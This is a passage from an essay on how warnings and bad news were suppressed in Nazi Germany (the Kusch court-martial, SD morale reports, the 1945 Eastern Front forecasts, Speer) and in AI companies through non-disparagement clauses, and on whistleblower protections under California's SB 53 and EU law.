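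Kusch's own patrols fitted the pattern. On 28 May 1943 he hit three ships of one convoy off Brazil. *Oskar-Heinz Kusch*, a profile on a website about the U-boat war, lists one as a total loss and two as damaged in its table, although its text credits him with sinking all three. While U-154 was on its way home in July, an aircraft surprised it and another boat, U-126, in the Bay of Biscay. Both dived, and Kusch's crew heard U-126 break up. On his second patrol, which lasted 80 days, he never got near a convoy, and aircraft attacked him repeatedly.

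These boats had to spend much of their time on the surface, where aircraft could find them. In 1943 the navy's leaders ordered a new type designed to fight submerged. If Kusch said in the mess that the old type was finished, his view was roughly the one that Dönitz's own building programme implied.

Dönitz claimed that giving up the U-boat war would free Allied forces to attack German cities, and crews believed him, according to the Second World War Research Group's review of Rust's book. This was a serious military argument for sending out the old boats even if they sank few ships. A commander could be right that the boats could no longer win and still have a reason to sail, and Kusch did sail.

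Kusch was also right that Germany would lose and that the supposed Jewish plot to destroy Germany was a propaganda lie. But according to Abel, he believed the Allies were bombing mainly military targets. That was largely wrong, since British bombers had deliberately attacked the built-up areas of German cities since 1942. A story he passed on about Hitler pulling down curtains and rolling on the floor was gossip.

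Kusch's view that defeat would be no disaster and his hope for Hitler's fall were political opinions. Shipping figures could not confirm or refute them, and a naval staff would have learned nothing from them about how to fight. His accusers cared far more about these opinions than about his view of the submarine, so the case is only a limited example of expert judgement being punished.

### Why Abel reported him

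Abel had several possible motives. He was a convinced Nazi. He also had a close friend aboard U-126, and reproached Kusch to his face for not searching longer for survivors, though the flotilla command judged that Kusch had acted correctly. Arno Funke, another officer hostile to Kusch, said that Abel was "filled with hatred" for Kusch from then on.

Abel also had a professional grievance. After the first patrol, Kusch rated him unfit to command a boat. In a second evaluation, written on Christmas Eve 1943, Kusch judged him fit but called him rigid, inflexible and of average ability. HistoryNet reports that Abel read it on 15 January 1944 and wrote his denunciation the same day. Another account dates the denunciation to 12 January. If that is right, the second evaluation cannot have provoked it.

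According to Nothdurft, Abel and Druschel had already planned a report during the second patrol and asked him to lead it. They told him that, as an army doctor, he had nothing to gain from Kusch's removal, so they evidently knew that an accusation from Abel would look self-interested.

The navy had also just invited such reports. In September 1943, after hearing that morale was sagging, Dönitz ordered military courts to deal "unmercifully and relentlessly" with complainers who forced their miserable opinions on their comrades. The flotilla commander at Lorient, Ernst Kals, held the order back for months because of its likely effect on morale, and gave it to U-154's officers only when they returned that December.

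Abel handed his report to the head of his training school, Heinrich Schmidt, who urged him to reconsider because it might look like spite. Abel refused. He had a doctorate in law, so he must have known that the accusation could end in a death sentence.

### The court-martial

The navy arrested Kusch on 20 January 1944 and brought him to Kiel five days later. His lawyer saw the files for the first time that evening. The trial took place the next day, 26 January, before the naval judge Karl-Heinrich Hagemann and two officers, including Otto Westphalen, another U-boat commander.

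Several enlisted men praised their captain. Winter and Janssen also spoke up for him, but they had not been aboard U-154 and could not testify about the remarks. Abel, Druschel, Funke and Nothdurft supplied the damaging evidence. Kusch admitted much of what they reported but tried to explain it as harmless. He said, for instance, that he and his officers had been discussing the boundary between genius and madness. He also admitted listening to foreign radio, mostly for music and news of Berlin. He rejected his lawyer's suggestion of a plea for clemency. HistoryNet attributes his refusal to confidence that he would win, while *Oskar-Heinz Kusch* attributes it to principle.

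Abel had also accused Kusch of cowardice for failing to pursue a convoy. The court dismissed that charge, the only one that concerned how Kusch fought.

The prosecutor asked for ten and a half years of penal servitude for undermining military strength and another year for the radio offence. After about 45 minutes, the judges sentenced Kusch to death, which surprised even the prosecutor. They found that he had undermined military strength in public, although his audience was the crew of a single submarine. According to Hartwig, they sentenced him to death because he had lost his belief in final victory, rejected National Socialism and criticised even Hitler. Hartwig concludes that they condemned him solely for his political statements.

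The navy's procedure encouraged severe sentences. Schulze (2011) explains in *„Reichseigenes Schuhwerk ist dem Verurteilten vorher auszuziehen …“* that the high command in Berlin had to confirm the Kiel court's sentences. It ordered a new trial when it considered a sentence too mild, and it often announced in advance that it would accept only a death sentence. A judge who was lenient risked having to try the case again, so it was safer to impose a harsh sentence and leave mercy to his superiors.

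### Dönitz and the question of mercy

Winter wrote Dönitz a long letter arguing that the charges rested on hearsay and that a court should retry the case. Dönitz replied that he could not change the regulations and that the decision belonged to Hermann Göring, the head of the air force. Janssen, Dönitz's former personal aide, travelled to France to plead with him. Dönitz promised to speak to Kusch and "look deep into his heart", but never contacted him.

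Accounts differ on who confirmed the sentence. According to HistoryNet, Göring and Wilhelm Keitel confirmed it on 10 April 1944. Hartwig writes that Hitler confirmed it after Dönitz and the navy's legal department had reviewed the case, which would give Dönitz a larger part in the outcome.

Dönitz had protected other commanders. Jürgen Oesten admitted after the war that he too had listened to enemy radio at sea in 1941, and that Dönitz had suppressed the matter when word reached headquarters. U-boat command also intervened when the Gestapo pursued Werner Henke. Dönitz and his staff could have stopped Kusch's case before it reached a judge, but they let it go ahead. Once the court had ruled, Dönitz may not have been able to save him.

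A firing squad shot Kusch on the morning of 12 May 1944 at a range near Kiel, where the navy is estimated to have executed hundreds of its men from 1943 onwards. Schulze takes his title from a 1941 leaflet of instructions for such executions. Under its rules, any state-owned shoes had to be removed before the medical detail put the dead man in his coffin, so that someone else could wear them.

Abel had died about three weeks earlier, when U-193, his first command, sank on its first patrol under him. U-154 sank on 3 July with Druschel aboard.

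### Rehabilitation

Kusch's father had the case reopened after the war, and prosecutors charged Hagemann with a crime against humanity. On 26 September 1950 a Kiel court acquitted him, ruling that an independent court had the discretion to impose the death sentence. The presiding judge had been a Nazi Party member. According to Schulze, this was the first acquittal of a former military judge who had passed a death sentence under section 5, and it became a precedent for many others. Erich Topp, a celebrated U-boat commander, later campaigned for Kusch and met resistance from fellow veterans, including Hans-Rudolf Rösing, who had opened the original proceedings.

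The Kiel prosecutor's office lifted the sentence on 16 September 1996, after Walle's research revived the case. The state's chief prosecutor said Kusch's offence had shown open-mindedness, foresight and courage. The navy was slower to honour him. In about 1999 its officer school put up a display for cadets that wrongly described the court as having condemned him expressly for cowardice, the only charge it had rejected. In 2021 the navy named a harbour mole at its Kiel base after him.

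### What other officers could learn from it

Officers had reason to be surprised by the verdict. Some later said that the navy would have treated such remarks as a minor irritation earlier in the war. Kusch had learned on U-103 what a commander could say, but by 1944 the navy tolerated less. Anyone following the case could see that his good record and the support of two former captains had not saved him.

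Kusch had written a frank evaluation of a subordinate who knew what Kusch said in private. Another commander in that position might also have concluded that it was safest to praise the subordinate, and such praise would have left headquarters knowing less about who was fit to command a U-boat.

These are inferences, since neither HistoryNet nor Hartwig identifies an officer who softened a patrol report or withheld a warning because of the verdict. The navy classified the case at the highest secrecy level, so many officers may have known little about it, although several from U-boat headquarters attended the trial. Kusch had also made his remarks to his juniors, and none of the charges concerned a report to his superiors. A commander could still tell headquarters, in official language, that aircraft had kept him away from every convoy.

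The documented fear dates from before the verdict. Kusch's friends had warned him, and Nothdurft recalled that people aboard were too frightened to listen. Dönitz already knew how many boats he was losing and had heard that his crews' morale was falling. By threatening the men who complained, he made it harder to tell whether morale was improving or the men had just stopped talking.

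## What the Nazi leadership was told about morale and the course of the war

The government, like Dönitz with his crews, found it hard to judge the morale of people it punished for complaining. It relied partly on the SS security service (*Sicherheitsdienst*, or SD). The SD's domestic branch, under Otto Ohlendorf, collected what people were saying and sent secret reports to senior Nazis from 1939 to 1944. Heinz Boberach's edited selection of these reports, *Meldungen aus dem Reich* ("Reports from the Reich", 1965), is named after the best-known series.

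### How the security service gathered opinion

*Elite im Verborgenen* (Schreiber 2008) draws on a surviving card index of 2,746 people who worked for the SD in Saxony, including judges, doctors and district administrators. The informants among them kept their role secret, so they could hear what colleagues and neighbours said when no official seemed to be present. Every Friday the Dresden staff described the mood where they lived and worked and noted any rumours. In September 1943 their chief, Clemens, told them to do this "purely objectively" and to distinguish between social groups.

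The SD helped to police discontent as well as measure it. In August 1941 its head office ordered local branches to trace rumours by asking each person who had told them, then questioning that person in turn. Four or five interviews were usually enough to find one of the places where a rumour had started. Ohlendorf also wanted jokes sorted. His staff tolerated "air-raid shelter humour" as a way of letting off steam, but a second category, spiteful jokes, was known as "concentration camp jokes" after what happened to the people who told them.

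Even so, some of what it collected was very frank. On 2 February 1943, the day of the surrender at Stalingrad, the Leipzig office told its superiors in Dresden that the mood in late January had been low enough to cause serious concern. Three days later it reported that trust in Hitler among the city's educated circles was badly shaken and in some cases gone. People in these circles argued that he was no great commander and had sacrificed hundreds of thousands of soldiers out of stubbornness.

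The pianist Karlrobert Kreiten said much the same to his mother's friend a few weeks later, and was hanged for it. An SD officer could report such opinions because he attributed them to others, and he could also surround them with more welcome news. The Leipzig office credited a speech by Goebbels with lifting the workers' mood, and quoted an informant who was glad that fashionable ladies with red fingernails would soon disappear.

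### Goebbels, Bormann and the charge of defeatism

Goebbels read the reports regularly and, according to Schreiber, took from them what suited his ideology. In January 1943 he concluded that the public wanted total war as soon as possible, as he did himself. But he could also learn from the reports, and in April he wrote in his diary that rumours about the military situation were again running ahead of events and might turn out to be right. His ministry also used the SD to test its propaganda. After Stalingrad, the ministry told newspapers to avoid words of mourning and asked the SD to monitor readers' reactions closely.

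The answers were often unflattering. When a Leipzig paper celebrated the shooting down of twenty enemy aircraft, the local SD reported that readers found this "a cheap comfort", since they assumed that 150 to 200 bombers had come. The SD recommended saying less about enemy losses because the public no longer believed in successes. Such reports were also an assessment of Goebbels's own work as propaganda minister. As defeats accumulated, the SD had almost only bad news to report, and Goebbels later called its reports defeatist.

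Martin Bormann, who ran the Nazi Party's central office, had already offered the SD a way to protect itself. In a 1942 circular he distinguished between the public's "mood", which might vary, and its "attitude" to Hitler and the war, which he said was sound. He blamed critical remarks on incorrigible pessimists and frightened members of the middle class. SD branches then told their local offices to assume that the attitude was sound "until proof of the contrary".

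The distinction was partly reasonable, because people can grumble and still do their duty, as a propaganda text in the German Propaganda Archive pointed out after four years of war. Schreiber thinks it helped the SD keep reporting the mood without embellishment. But it also settled in advance the most important question, whether the complaints mattered. An official in Berlin could read page after page of them and still find the assurance that none did.

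SD officers sometimes challenged that assurance. On 29 November 1943 they told Bormann's own office that criticism was coming from wide sections of the population as well as from opponents and habitual grumblers. They took this as a sign of "a certain reduction in trust in the leadership", in the translation on the German History in Documents and Images (GHDI) site. The wording is cautious, but a willing reader could have understood the warning.

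By then fewer people were receiving such news. In mid-1943 the SD replaced its general reports with a new series, "SD Reports on Domestic Questions", for a smaller readership. In the summer of 1944 it gave up that series too, under pressure from Bormann and Robert Ley, the head of the Nazi labour organisation. Archivportal-D's *SD-Berichte zu Inlandfragen* lists the subjects of one volume of the series, which include the bilberry harvest, Whitsun travel, young men's teeth and the harassment of passengers in sleeping cars, as well as black-market trading and the relocation of industry.

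After the series ended, the SD kept gathering opinion and sending Goebbels's ministry quick reports on how the public had received his speeches and Hitler's. He valued these reports despite his complaints. On 17 April 1945 an office in Berlin was still recording rumours that the Americans would reach the city before the Soviets, and a joke that the meat ration would come from the oxen who still believed in victory. Accounts of the SD's decline in these years rest largely on what its former officers claimed after the war, when they had good reason to play down their importance.

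This is the clearest case of doubts being lost as they were reported upward. Officials recorded the doubts they heard and passed them on, but more senior men first told them how to interpret what they heard and then reduced the number of people who saw the reports. Fear played a part, since the SD adopted Bormann's formula to avoid being accused of defeatism itself. But the regime did not punish Ohlendorf, who kept his post until it collapsed. The Americans later hanged him for the roughly 90,000 murders committed by the killing squad he had led in the Soviet Union.

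### The forecast of January 1945

Foreign Armies East, an intelligence department of the army high command, estimated the Red Army's strength and predicted where it would attack. Its chief from 1942 was Reinhard Gehlen. After the war, he and other officers maintained that they had given Hitler sober forecasts and received only accusations of defeatism in return. Wilhelm and de Jong (1974), in *Zwei Legenden aus dem Dritten Reich*, compared this story with the department's files and found it badly misleading.

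The department had often been wrong. In June 1944, nine days before the Soviet offensive that destroyed Army Group Centre in Belarus, it expected the main attack further south and doubted that the Soviets were strong enough for a wide advance towards Minsk. On 15 August, five days before a major Soviet attack in Romania, Gehlen's deputy still considered one unlikely. The department then predicted a great offensive in Poland for 26 October, 7 November, the end of November, 10 December, 19 December and 1 January. All of these predictions were wrong, and anyone who disliked its warnings could cite them as false alarms.

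Heinz Guderian, the chief of the army general staff, took the next warning to Hitler on Christmas Eve 1944. *The January Offensive*, a chapter of a US Army history, describes the visit. Guderian wanted Hitler to end his failing offensive in the Ardennes, in Belgium and Luxembourg, and send the spare troops east. Hitler dismissed the figures for Soviet strength as "the greatest bluff since Genghis Kahn". At dinner Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told Guderian not to worry so much. The next day, while Guderian was travelling and could not be reached, Hitler sent an armoured corps away to Hungary.

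The officers of Army Group A, who held the front in southern Poland, had meanwhile run a war game and found that the Soviets could break through and reach the border of Silesia in six days. To give themselves a fighting chance, they proposed to withdraw to a shorter line during the two nights before the attack. Guderian approved the plan and took it to Hitler on 9 January, along with a similar one from Army Group Centre.

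Hitler rejected both. Guderian said that Hitler refused to believe the intelligence estimates and declared that their author belonged in an asylum. Guderian had reason to make himself look right, but the surviving part of a stenographer's record is consistent with his story. In it Hitler complained about earlier retreats in Russia and told those who were "beginning to whine" to consider what the Russians had endured at Leningrad. He was still disputing the figures that night, and said that even if the Soviets had all those guns, they could fire only ten or a dozen rounds from each. In fact, the Soviets had stockpiled 2.5 million shells for 8,700 guns and mortars in one bridgehead alone, or nearly 290 rounds for each.

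The two Soviet army groups facing Germany's Army Group A together had 2.2 million men and 6,400 tanks and self-propelled guns. Army Group A had about 400,000 men and 1,150 tanks. Hitler's experts had estimated a Soviet advantage of a little over 2.3 to 1 along the whole eastern front, and the true figure was higher. The attack began on 12 January. A week later Soviet troops had crossed the border into Silesia, and by the end of the month they were on the Oder, forty miles from Berlin.

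The warning's usefulness depends on when the department recognised the direction of the main attack. *The January Offensive* dates this to December. Wilhelm and de Jong date it to 5 January, and note that until then Gehlen had expected the Soviets to turn south into Czechoslovakia. If they are right, the warning came too late for any large regrouping, but Hitler would still have had time to approve the two-night withdrawal.

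On 15 January the intelligence staff told Hitler that the forces in the east could not stop the offensive. He then released an armoured army from the west, but intended most of it for Hungary because he had decided that the war depended on the oil fields there. Germany was short of fuel because Allied bombing had shut down nearly all of its large synthetic fuel plants, but the Hungarian fields did not produce enough petrol even for the army group defending them.

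In this case, Hitler was told of doubts about the war and given figures to support them. On 4 January, Gehlen even had a courier take a briefing note meant for Guderian to a general on Hitler's staff, apparently without permission. Zinser, the insurance official in Lodz, had been sentenced to death after pointing out to his staff that Russia had more young men than Germany. Guderian made a much stronger version of that argument to Hitler in person. Hitler insulted him but kept him in his post until late March, when he sent him on leave. Gehlen lost his post in April, and neither he nor Guderian was tried.

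### The order to report truthfully

Officers who acted on a pessimistic view had less protection. On 16 January, apparently before Hitler arrived in Berlin, the army high command gave Army Group A freedom to manoeuvre in central Poland, including permission to leave Warsaw. When Hitler saw the directive, he had it replaced with an order to hold the city. When the new order arrived, the garrison had destroyed its supplies and was already leaving.

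Hitler suspected sabotage, and *The January Offensive* concedes that he had some grounds, since no officer who knew him could have expected him to approve the first directive. On 18 January he had the three senior officers of the operations branch arrested. The next day he signed an order that made every commander from division upwards personally responsible for reporting any planned attack or withdrawal early enough for him to forbid it. He also threatened "Draconian punishment" for any attempt to gloss over the facts.

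The order was mainly about control. Hitler wanted accurate information so that he could stop retreats, and he did not invite opinions about the war. But under it, a commander who reported that he could not hold his line might lose his command or worse, and he might also be punished if he said he could and the line broke. He could try to give the facts without the conclusion, but the conclusion was hard to miss when an army had only parts of two divisions left.

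Fourth Panzer Army was in roughly that state on 19 January, when its new superior, Ferdinand Schörner, ordered it to stop the Soviet advance on Breslau. Schörner had taken over Army Group A after Hitler dismissed its commander, and the army group's reports immediately became more confident. On 18 January his headquarters announced that it could defend the Upper Silesian industrial region "successfully" if two armoured divisions arrived soon. It said it could also halt another Soviet thrust with newly raised forces, but did not say where they would come from. Schörner's troops left the region before the end of the month.

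On 4 February Schörner assured Hitler that he had largely contained the first Soviet onslaught. This was more accurate than his earlier optimistic claims, since a thaw had set in and the Soviets had paused on the Oder. He was not punished for those earlier claims. His reputation for ruthlessness sometimes let him order retreats that Hitler would have forbidden anyone else. A commander who sounded confident therefore gained some freedom to act on the facts, while Hitler refused Guderian, who presented them openly. Himmler was secure enough to be blunt. When he took command of another army group in late January, he reported "nothing but a big hole" between the Vistula and the Oder.

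### Albert Speer's memoranda

Speer, the armaments minister, misled Hitler for most of 1944, though he is often remembered for telling him the truth in 1945. On 20 July 1944 he wrote to Hitler that Germany could still win if it managed its manpower strictly. Two weeks later he refused to give the party's regional leaders any figures on fuel, saying it was enough if he carried that worry alone. In December he boasted that the year's tank production could re-equip the entire field army. Wilhelm and de Jong calculate that Germany needed twice as many tanks just to maintain its existing strength.

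These speeches misled other powerful men. Konstantin Hierl, head of the state labour service, complained to Himmler in August 1944 that he could not reconcile Speer's impressive numbers with the shortages he saw among the troops. Guderian was begging him for rifles and field kitchens to equip new armoured divisions. Speer was still reassuring senior commanders on 13 January 1945, the day after the Soviet offensive began. He admitted only on 27 January, in a circular, that the army had on average about a third less equipment than it was supposed to have.

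Speer changed his message when Germany lost Upper Silesia, which had replaced the bombed Ruhr as its main source of coal and basic metals. The army abandoned the region between 28 and 30 January. In a memorandum to Hitler dated 30 January, Speer wrote that after this loss German industry could no longer supply the front, and that soldiers' courage could not make up for the enemy's superiority in weapons. In a second memorandum, dated 15 March, he predicted that the economy would finally collapse within four to eight weeks. He urged Hitler to leave the population the means to survive. On 19 March Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's transport, industry and supplies.

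In his memoirs, Speer recalled that after the first memorandum Hitler threatened to treat anyone who told others the war was lost as a traitor, whatever his rank. The story fits Hitler's reply to Guderian, but it should be treated with caution because Speer had used the memoranda in his defence at Nuremberg and spent much of his later life presenting himself as the honest technician at Hitler's court. The memoranda are better evidence than his account of Hitler's reaction, and they show that the minister who knew most about German industry told Hitler in writing that it was finished.

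They also show that Speer was among those who failed to pass on bad news before January 1945. After that he reported it to Hitler, who overruled him, but he kept his ministry until Hitler's death. He was not the only senior figure to speak up. According to Goebbels, in *Tagebücher 1945*, the SS general Sepp Dietrich was criticising Hitler's measures in early March.

### Fear or refusal

There is good evidence that officials made reports more hopeful as they passed them upwards. For July 1944, the army's raw count of destroyed Soviet aircraft was 1,708, but the final figure was 3,270. Wilhelm and de Jong think the staff responsible were probably protecting their prestige or avoiding criticism from above, though some may have believed the higher numbers. In the same letter to Himmler, Hierl called the "mendacious covering up" of failures a cancer in the army. He thought it went back to the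 Kaiser's time and had got worse since, so Nazi terror cannot be its only cause.

Some doubts seem never to have been voiced. The army had years of statistics on both sides' losses, from which someone could have worked out that attrition would never hurt the Soviet Union more than it hurt Germany. Wilhelm and de Jong found nobody in a responsible office who attempted the calculation, but they do not show that fear was the reason. German staff officers had long tended to neglect supply and production, and Gehlen's department also convinced itself that the Red Army could not replace its casualties.

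But the errors mostly made Germany's position look better than it was, and it still looked terrible. The army's own comparison for 1 July 1944 listed 2.7 million German and allied soldiers in the east against more than 5 million Soviet soldiers, and 3,685 tanks and assault guns against 12,000.

Hitler's own words also suggest that he knew how badly the war was going. In late December 1944 he told a general that neither side could endure the war for as long again as it had already lasted. On 28 December he admitted to a group of commanders that the Ardennes offensive had failed and that Germany was now fighting for its existence. But he warned them not to infer that he was thinking of losing. He refused to judge a looming defeat in sober military terms, and told them that the will of the leadership decided wars. In *Witness to Barbarism*, a witness to his conferences recalls that when Hitler's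 train passed through ruins, he or someone in his entourage had the window shades pulled down. If Hitler gave the order himself, he probably knew about the destruction outside.

At the very top, then, refusal to accept bad news explains more than ignorance does. Fear had more effect on the people below, including party leaders who relied on Speer's figures and generals who saw only their own part of the front.

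The regime could also lose information through its choice of advisers. On 31 December 1944, Gehlen wrote a memorandum on how to save the eastern front. Hitler would soon call his estimates insane. Gehlen wanted to assemble 20 to 30 divisions and brigades from the west and Hungary and strike back, after which the Soviet Union might accept a political settlement. He did not explain how these units would move without fuel, or why the enemy would not attack the fronts they had left. Even with these reinforcements, the Germans in Poland would have remained outnumbered by at least two to one.

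Wilhelm and de Jong suspect that only an officer who could almost always see a way to avoid defeat would have lasted so long in Gehlen's job. If they are right, even Hitler's most pessimistic intelligence adviser was optimistic about the war. Gehlen could warn of a coming offensive, and on 5 January he described it fairly well, but at the turn of the year he was not telling his superiors that Germany had lost.

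## Silencing clauses in AI companies' contracts and the laws that followed

No law forbids an employee of an AI company to say that a model is unready for release, but until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. It also forbade them to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) made the terms public on 17 May.

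This non-disparagement clause silenced former employees, though it did not stop current ones from warning their managers. Former employees are often a regulator's best witnesses because they know how the company works and no longer depend on it for a salary. Those bound by the clause could not mention the agreement either, so an outsider who heard no complaints from former staff couldn't tell whether they were content or bound by contract.

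Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders, refused to sign a silencing clause. His refusal put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on social media the day after Piper's report. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post, which said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity and carried his signature. Executives do sign papers they haven't studied, so his account may be true. If so, the head of OpenAI did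 not know how the company was discouraging criticism.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and never would, whether or not they had signed. The promise covered Kokotajlo too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most past employees from the clause. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI Fallout* suspected that some prominent safety staff had not received the message, and pointed out that anyone still bound by the clause couldn't say so. He had no evidence, but the secrecy of the original terms made his suspicion hard to rule out.

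### Other complaints in 2024

OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, about a month before Piper's report. In June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and had shared it with board members. He said the company reprimanded him for this and later told him that the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again.

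OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information. He acknowledged sending three outside researchers a document about future safety measures, but said he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often shared drafts this way. In July the company told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with how he described its security.

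Neither side disputes that he raised security concerns or that he sent a document outside the company. They disagree about which of these led to his dismissal, and outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement without the company's internal records. His former colleagues had to decide whom to believe, and anyone who believed him had a reason not to write to the board.

On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking about the dangers they saw. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower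 protections*, they asked companies, among other things, to stop using agreements that block criticism, to stop punishing critics financially, and to provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

The next month the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. They alleged that its agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC and required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to the authorities. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports a spokesperson's reply that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Both claims could be true if the policy granted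 a right that the contracts appeared to take away, in which case a cautious employee would have obeyed the contract.

Anthropic had to correct its own contracts that summer. In July 2024, one of its co-founders acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) credits Anthropic with publicly renouncing the clauses.

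Both companies have since dropped these terms but still have confidentiality agreements. OpenAI (2026) forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects, and cites its technology's importance to national security. The concern is reasonable, since rival companies and hostile governments would like to know how a frontier model works. But a tester can hardly explain why a model is unready without describing it, so what she can safely say depends heavily on which disclosures the law protects.

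### California's SB 53

The governor of California signed the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. Other companies may have crossed the threshold since.

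The strongest protection goes to "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an incident occurs, for example, when loss of control over a model kills or injures someone. LawAI thinks most employees who work on AI safety probably qualify, but a court could read the definition more narrowly. Contractors do not qualify, although companies often hire them to test models. Outside evaluators have no protection from retaliation either.

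A covered employee may disclose information if she has reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, or that what the developer is doing poses a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. In addition, the model must do one of the following:

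- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall below the threshold, whereas New York protects employees who report a significant danger to even one person. It also expects the threshold to discourage reporting, because the harm from a new kind of AI risk is hard to calculate.

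The employee can take her information to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. SB 53 does not protect her if she goes to a journalist. Employees who are not "covered" can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, but that law does not protect warnings about dangers that are legal.

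Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous disclosures. The company must give each person who uses it monthly updates, and must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any the employee has accused. This could improve oversight a lot, because warnings would reach the company's leaders without passing through managers who might soften them.

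If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She must show that her disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider the "chilling effect on other covered employees" when deciding.

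The burden of proof matters because an employer can usually offer another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety a few weeks earlier. The company said her departure was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. SB 53 would make that easier, but only for disclosures it covers, and concerns about child safety would probably not meet its definition of a catastrophic risk.

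Fines are a weak deterrent. LawAI calculates that the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, but up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. According to the San Francisco Public Press, late changes to the bill cut the fine for "catastrophic" incidents from $10 million to $1 million and removed any mention of third-party audits. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored the bill, later indicated he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes to its whistleblower protections.

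A protected warning may also achieve little. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger is serious but the company has broken no law. From January 2027, the attorney general must still publish an anonymised annual summary of employee reports. A low number of reports will be hard to interpret, since employees may have few concerns or may not trust the system enough to use it.

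### A tester who wants more time

Suppose a safety tester at OpenAI tells her manager that a release date three weeks away leaves too little time to test a new model. She has found nothing alarming, but she worries that nobody has looked hard enough. The company dismisses her soon afterwards. Would SB 53 protect what she said?

The law probably would not protect her. She is almost certainly a covered employee, and the law allows her to tell her manager. But to count as a warning of danger, what she says must concern a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and she can say only that the company does not yet know whether the model is dangerous. If she had seen the model give useful instructions for making a pathogen, she could have named the weapon and estimated the harm.

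She might argue instead that OpenAI had broken SB 53 itself. The law requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks and how it reviews the results when deciding whether to deploy a model. If OpenAI's framework promised a particular test before release and the company released the model without running it, the tester could report a violation without having to identify any danger.

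The law might not protect the tester before the release, though. It covers an employee who reasonably believes that the developer "has violated" the rules. Three weeks before release, OpenAI could still postpone the launch or assign more testers, so it might not have violated anything yet. Courts must construe the act liberally, and a judge might extend the protection to a violation that was about to happen, but the tester could not rely on that when deciding whether to speak.

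She would have another argument if the company made a misleading public statement. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. If OpenAI announced that it had completed its planned safety tests, and she knew it had dropped half of them, she could report the announcement. The company could reply that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. But the announcement would probably come with the launch, too late to give her more time.

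The anonymous channel would help her only slightly. It requires good faith, which is easier to show than reasonable cause, but she must still believe there is a specific danger or a violation. The company only has to share such disclosures with its directors quarterly, so they might not see her message until after the release. LawAI warns that an employee who uses the channel in good faith but lacks reasonable cause has no claim under this part of the law if the company identifies and punishes her.

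One argument for drawing the line here is that every release leaves some possible tests undone, and if the law protected every complaint about a schedule, courts would have to examine many ordinary workplace disagreements. But before a deadline, a tester can often honestly say only "we don't know enough yet." SB 53 gives her a reason to wait until she has found something specific, or to overstate how specific her evidence is. Her safest course would be to check the schedule against the company's published framework and tell her manager which commitment it would break.

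### European law and the bill in Congress

The European Union gives such a tester more protection. Since 2 August 2026, its Whistleblowing Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. People who reported such breaches before then had to rely mainly on confidentiality, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says enforcement of the act began on the same date.

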